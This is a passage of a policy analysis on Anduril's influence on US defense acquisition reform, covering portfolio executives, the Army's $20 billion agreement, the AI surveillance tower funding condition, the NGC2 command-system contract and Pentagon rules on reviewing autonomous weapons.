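A production contract pays for one batch of drones. Funding continues only if someone in the Army adopts the drone, writes it into the service's five-year spending plan and defends it each year, and Congress appropriates the money. Palantir's Maven, which helps the military identify targets, recently moved to this kind of lasting funding by becoming a program of record.

In 2022, Anduril proposed large new programs led by software companies. In the Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, Pentagon leaders instead grouped related programs into portfolios, each under a portfolio acquisition executive who can move money between programs as performance and schedules require. The law firm Steptoe reports that these executives will serve at least four years, with pay tied to on-time delivery. Section 1802 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA put the position into law, according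 to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*.

For a start-up, this could shorten the valley of death. An executive with four drone programs could take money from a failing one to buy the start-up's product, as far as Congress allows such transfers. But the executive could also take money away from the start-up, which makes its funding less secure.

Steptoe warns that portfolio executives could strengthen a few dominant suppliers, including "emerging" ones such as Palantir, and that rewards for speed could lead bidders to neglect quality. The strategy offers some protection by requiring at least two qualified sources for hardware, and government rights over critical software so that no single vendor controls its upkeep. Both requirements would limit Anduril's pricing power as much as Lockheed's.

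### Requests and results

| | Anduril's public request | Others who asked | November 2025 strategy | Fiscal 2026 NDAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buying | Set prices for finished products, with margins that reward private research | Senator Wicker, Palantir | Commercial products first | Written finding before custom purchases; cost exemptions for nontraditional firms |
| OTs and production | Faster move to production; a meaningful contract after each competition | Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Eric Schmidt | Continues an earlier preference for OTs in software | Follow-on production after any commercial solutions opening |
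| Programs of record | Large programs led by software firms; more use of existing programs | Wicker, for portfolios | Portfolio executives | Portfolio executives in law |

The government moved in Anduril's direction on commercial items, Other Transactions and programs of record, but it adopted little that Anduril alone had proposed. Holland & Knight (2025) trace the fiscal 2026 reforms to two bills, Wicker's FoRGED Act of December 2024 and the House's SPEED Act of June 2025. Neither Anduril's 2022 proposals nor Brose's testimony included the cost exemption in section 1826, the most valuable change for a company like Anduril.

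The fiscal 2027 bills are less favorable. The House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, a week after a vote to take up the Senate's version, S. 4784, failed 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Businesses were still lobbying both armed services committees in October, when the committees received the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

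The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill says it would speed up purchases of low-cost munitions, which Anduril makes, and hold the Pentagon accountable for carrying out the 2026 reforms. The bill would also make contractors justify any restrictions on their technical data. Anduril has a good legal basis for such restrictions because it pays for much of its own development, but it would have to document them. Another clause would limit shareholder payouts at companies without an approved plan to expand production. That would mainly affect established contractors, which pay regular dividends.

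### The Army's $20 billion agreement

Reformers say that easier entry will bring more competition. Anduril's agreement with the Army is an early test of that claim, because the company is no longer a newcomer. The U.S. Army (2026) announced the agreement on March 13 as a way to merge more than 120 separate purchases of Anduril's commercial products into one contract. The contract runs for five years, with an option for five more. It has a ceiling of $20 billion, which the Army has not committed to spend. Prices are fixed, with discounts for volume.

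An Anduril official called the agreement an "ordering guide" that any federal agency can buy from, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An 'Ordering Guide'*. The first order was for $87.7 million, or 0.4 percent of the $20 billion ceiling. If agencies used the full amount over ten years, orders would average $2 billion a year. Commercial sales are exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, so none of those orders should cause the company to lose its nontraditional status.

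The 120 purchases suggest that easier entry worked for Anduril, which built up its business through many small deals. It is less certain to work for the next company. The Army already had a similar agreement with Palantir, capped at $10 billion, and Mathews (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the Pentagon is placing big bets on a few start-ups.

The Army says the agreement "will not substitute for competition on any future programs." But much of what agencies buy from Anduril will be repeat orders of products they already use, which that promise doesn't cover. An officer with $60 million for drones can now order Anduril's at agreed prices and skip weeks of negotiation. To buy a smaller rival's drone, she would have to start a new contract or OT. The rival could generally challenge Anduril's order only by arguing that it exceeded the scope of the Army agreement.

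## Anduril in the debates over the defense budget, software and autonomous weapons

Easier purchasing rules help Anduril only if the Pentagon has money for the kind of weapons the company makes and is willing to field them. Anduril's executives have therefore also argued publicly about how to divide the defense budget, how the military should develop software, and how much a weapon may do without human involvement.

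### A few costly weapons or many cheap ones

Brose argued his case on the budget in a 2020 book, *The Kill Chain*, and again as a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. At Hoover he made the same complaint about large crewed ships and aircraft that he later made to Congress about missiles. Hoover's *Moneyball Military* describes the alternative, a force with very large numbers of smaller, cheaper autonomous systems. The title refers to a baseball team that competed with richer rivals by buying undervalued players.

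Much of the argument concerns what happens after losses. Losing one of ten large ships removes a tenth of the fleet, and a replacement takes years, while losing one of a thousand drones makes very little difference. Stassis reports that Brose said in June 2026 that Anduril designs weapons that workers can assemble with minimal training and simple tools, so that output can grow ten- or twentyfold. A year earlier, he told a conference he hoped the Pentagon would put less emphasis on programs of record and formal requirements, according to Defense One (2025). That hope is somewhat at odds with the company's 2022 request for large new software programs and with its existing program of record at the border.

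The Pentagon planned to spend $13.4 billion on autonomous and remotely operated systems in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). That is only about 1.3 percent of a budget of about $1 trillion. Congress could double that amount without raising the total by cutting everything else by about 1.4 percent. Toh and Ayoub point out that the category is a poor measure of AI spending, because it includes the full cost of the drones and leaves out AI inside other systems.

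The administration instead proposed a fiscal 2027 defense budget of $1.5 trillion, up from $1.0 trillion, according to Brookings (2026). Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing, covered by The Cipher Brief in May 2026, that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, would rise from $225 million to $55 billion. That would still be only 3.7 percent of the proposed total, and the rest of the budget would grow by about $445 billion.

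Congress may not provide all of the requested money. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) reported that the request relies on hundreds of billions of dollars from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. Defense Daily reported that House appropriators' defense bill comes to $1.07 trillion. If Congress does not approve the reconciliation money, drones will have to compete with ships and aircraft for funding.

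*Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler 2025), co-written by William Hartung, a longtime critic of Pentagon spending, asked whether new companies would take business from the established contractors or whether budgets would rise to satisfy both. The fiscal 2027 request suggests that budgets will rise. So far the newcomers have displaced very little. Pentagon contracts averaged about $480 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and a third of the money went to five companies. Anduril's $912 million of defense revenue in fiscal 2025 is about 0.2 percent of that yearly average.

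Anduril replies that the two kinds of weapon do different jobs. Brose says that a military with only Tomahawks will fire Tomahawks at everything, so a stock of cheap missiles would preserve the expensive ones. The Reagan Foundation similarly wants to expand spending on new technology while keeping critical older systems, and warns that a larger budget alone will not help if defense technology companies still get under 1 percent of contract spending. This is a reasonable case for buying both kinds of weapon, but it leaves open which older programs the country could do without. Milam also didn't name any when she proposed a new split for munitions.

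### The border towers

Anduril's spring 2026 lobbying filing names one program of record, the Autonomous Surveillance Towers. They belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, so their funding is separate from the Pentagon's budget. Each tower uses cameras, other sensors and software to detect people and vehicles and alert agents, so agents no longer have to watch the video feeds. Anduril began supplying the towers in 2018, and CBP made them a program of record in 2020.

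Anduril was one of three main suppliers of border towers in 2022, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP Releases RFP For Consolidated Border Surveillance Tower Program* (2022). Anduril made the autonomous towers, while Elbit and General Dynamics made older types. CBP planned to combine all the towers into a single program with up to three contractors.

The yearly budgets for that program were modest. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* lists $174 million for fiscal 2024, nearly $102 million for 2025, a proposed $138.7 million for 2026 and a requested $96.6 million for 2027, about $511 million in total. CBP expects to spend about twice that, $1 billion, from a single 2025 law, according to a GAO finding reported by EFF, a digital rights group. The number of towers would grow from 830 to 2,300 by 2034.

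Congress passed Public Law 119-21, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, through reconciliation. Section 90004, included in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004*, 2025), gives Customs and Border Protection (CBP) $6.168 billion, available until September 2029, for eight purposes that include surveillance technology. CBP may not spend any of it on towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested them and accepted them as autonomous. The section defines an autonomous system as one that uses AI or other algorithms to detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time, and that can adjust its operations without continuous human control.

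The section names no company, but at first only Anduril qualified. In July 2025 a CBP spokesperson confirmed that it was the only approved tower vendor, according to The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025).

Members of Congress had heard about this problem before they passed the law. In April 2025, Correa's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) would have made the money available for towers still "developing and demonstrating autonomous capabilities." According to the explanation in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Action* (2025), CBP had not yet formalized its testing program, so the existing wording would exclude companies still going through it. The committee rejected the amendment 19 to 12, with one Democrat joining the Republicans.

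The condition then became stricter in most respects. In the House version, AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 60003* (2025), it covered only $2.766 billion for surveillance technology, and any part of the federal government could approve a tower. The House definition required only that a system identify things staff would otherwise pick out by hand. The version the Senate Budget Committee published allowed only CBP to approve towers and applied the condition to the whole sum, though only on the two land borders.

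The condition began in the House and changed in the Senate, but the drafts don't show who first proposed it. No public record shows that Anduril supplied the wording. The company lists the act in its lobbying filings without stating a position on any clause, and it did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

Anduril's exclusive position lasted less than ten months. General Dynamics announced on April 22, 2026 that its towers had passed CBP certification, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. That spring, CBP's commissioner told Congress that four vendors had passed. In June, General Dynamics won a $71 million tower order that could grow to $115 million, according to its information technology business, GDIT (2026).

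The head start was still valuable. In December 2025, four months before General Dynamics announced its approval, CBP gave Anduril a $363 million contract for more than 200 long-range towers, as Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports. The Intercept was right that the law favored Anduril at first, but the "monopoly" it described was temporary.

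Congress has kept the condition. The Secure America Act of June 2026 repeats it for a $3.45 billion account, according to Biometric Update, and the 2026 homeland security funding law bars the use of some funds for surveillance systems that are not autonomous. Anduril lists both laws in its spring filing. They now benefit every approved vendor, but not makers of simpler towers. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) quotes Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog that wants a more robust evaluation of whether the technology works. An earlier "virtual wall" ran late and over budget before the government canceled it in 2011.

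### Buying software in yearly releases

The Pentagon's ordinary acquisition process is a poor fit for software, because programmers may change a product every few weeks while officials approve its requirements years ahead. In 2020, on orders from Congress, the Pentagon created a separate software acquisition pathway. Under it, a program office writes a short statement of needs and agrees with the future users on how they will take part. Developers build a basic version and the users try it. The program must show that the software is fit for operational use within a year of first spending money on it, and must then deliver new capability at least once a year.

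In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this pathway the preferred one for all software development, including software in weapons. He also told officials to use OTs or commercial solutions openings by default when buying through it.

The order suits Anduril, which asked in 2022 for competitions between working products, but it does not guarantee new companies more business. Toh and Ayoub note that most OT money has gone to established prime contractors, and that companies can keep more rights to technology the government paid for, which may raise the cost of later repairs. Anduril's spring 2026 filing refers only to "acquisition policy" and does not mention the order.

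### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's largest recent software project, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is an example of this style of buying. NGC2 is meant to put sensors, weapons and applications on one network so that commanders can share data and decide faster. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril an OT worth about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Lockheed Martin built a parallel system for another division.

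Serious security problems appeared within two months. In an internal memo in September 2025, an Army chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the Anduril team's prototype "very high risk." He wrote that the Army could not control which users saw which data, monitor what they did, or verify that the software was secure. Some applications from other companies contained known serious vulnerabilities. After reporters obtained the memo in October, Army officials said the review had worked as intended and they had already dealt with the main problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. The Army did not publish a full account of the fixes, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were.

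In May 2026, Anduril tested the system at a larger scale, running it on more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attacks, according to *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (Ceder, 2026). In June, the Army chose Anduril's version of the common data layer, the software through which the system's other parts exchange information, over Lockheed's. A July exercise in the Mojave Desert involved 10,000 participants. Army leaders called it a success but conceded that the hardware performed poorly in the heat, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Some of the drones there were not yet connected to NGC2, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

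The Army signed a contract with Anduril on September 30, 2026, and the company announced it in October. The contract is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, but the Army has committed only $162.8 million, or 9 percent of the maximum, for the first period. That money will extend the data layer to I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart across the Pacific.

The Army awarded this contract less than 15 months after the prototype agreement, much faster than the usual wait for a new budget line. NGC2 was already a top Army priority, so Anduril did not have to find a sponsor for an unrequested product. The Army also did much of what Anduril recommended in 2022 by paying two companies to build working systems, comparing them, and giving the winner a large contract.

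Later competition will depend on how open the data layer is. When Anduril announced the award, it said that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system. Other companies can supply applications and sensors, but they will all have to connect through software that Anduril leads. If the Army owns the technical interfaces, it can replace Anduril later at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, each new connection will make switching more expensive.

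### What an autonomous weapon must pass

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, permits autonomous weapons but generally requires senior officials to review them. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further operator input once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen.

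If a soldier marks a tank on a screen and a drone flies out to destroy it, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the soldier instead sends it to patrol a valley and attack any radar it finds, it is acting as an autonomous weapon. The hardware can be identical in both cases, so a software update alone may move a drone into the stricter category.

Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon twice. Before development, they check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Before fielding, they must verify that troops can use the weapon within the laws of war. The directive also requires realistic testing. Human judgment can also mean deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, so the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

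Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from senior review, as are weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as directed energy that disables a drone. Officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Toh and Ayoub report that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through senior review. In 2023 the Pentagon would not say whether this was still true. Since 2025, Congress has required the department to report waivers to the defense committees.

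The 2023 revision was still in force in spring 2026, but its testing standard is looser than that of the 2012 original. The original required tests to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimize failures, while the revision requires "sufficient confidence" without defining it. Ernst told the May hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate."

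The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half and ended its contractor support. His order left 46 people to oversee 268 weapons systems. The services still run their own tests, but they have a stake in their programs' success.

### Anduril's views on autonomy and testing

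Anduril's executives have openly defended autonomous weapons. Stephens said in an interview that an accountable person should be in the loop for any decision that could kill. Luckey puts more emphasis on the flaws of the alternatives, and in a 2024 talk he asked what moral high ground there was in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. Their positions are compatible if Stephens means that a person must take responsibility for deploying a weapon that then picks its own targets, but not if he means that a person must approve every strike.

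In response to the failures of its drones and of boats running Lattice, Anduril acknowledged the value of tests that catch problems "in controlled settings rather than in the field", as quoted by Toh and Ayoub.

Anduril's spring 2026 filing shows that it lobbied on "funding and policies" for unmanned and autonomous systems. The filing does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the test office, and no public record shows that the company asked the government to weaken either.

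### Stronger checks or more speed

Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon should specify a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing, so that an operator can correct a mistake. Software that identifies objects well in clear images makes more errors when the picture is grainy or poorly lit, and damage from earlier strikes can make a civilian building look like a military one. Human oversight may not help much if the operator has learned to trust the software. Toh and Ayoub also want clearer rules on whether the operator, the commander or the manufacturer is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm.

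Poor testing can waste money too. The Army spent about $1.5 billion on Microsoft's augmented reality headset before a congressman revealed in 2023 that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. The inspector general had found that officials never defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. Anduril took over the program in 2025.

Brose cites recent wars to argue for speed. He thinks the United States has worried too much about perfecting technology and has treated failure as unacceptable, while Ukraine keeps building, testing and changing its weapons. Supporters of autonomy add that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which makes a drone useless if it cannot act alone, and that an enemy who accepts fewer limits gains an advantage.

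Ukraine's experience supports both sides. Front-line use exposes flaws quickly, but several American start-ups sent drones there that could not fly as far as advertised and were easily jammed by the Russians, and soldiers discovered those faults when they needed the drones to work. A crashed cheap drone costs little, but a later software update cannot undo the deaths a drone can cause by attacking the wrong building.

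Most of the delay that Anduril complains about comes from requirements, budgets and contracts, and the Pentagon could speed up all three without weakening its reviews of autonomous weapons. NGC2 suggests that independent scrutiny doesn't have to be slow. An Army official outside the program found serious flaws within two months of the first award, and a large contract for the system still followed a year later.
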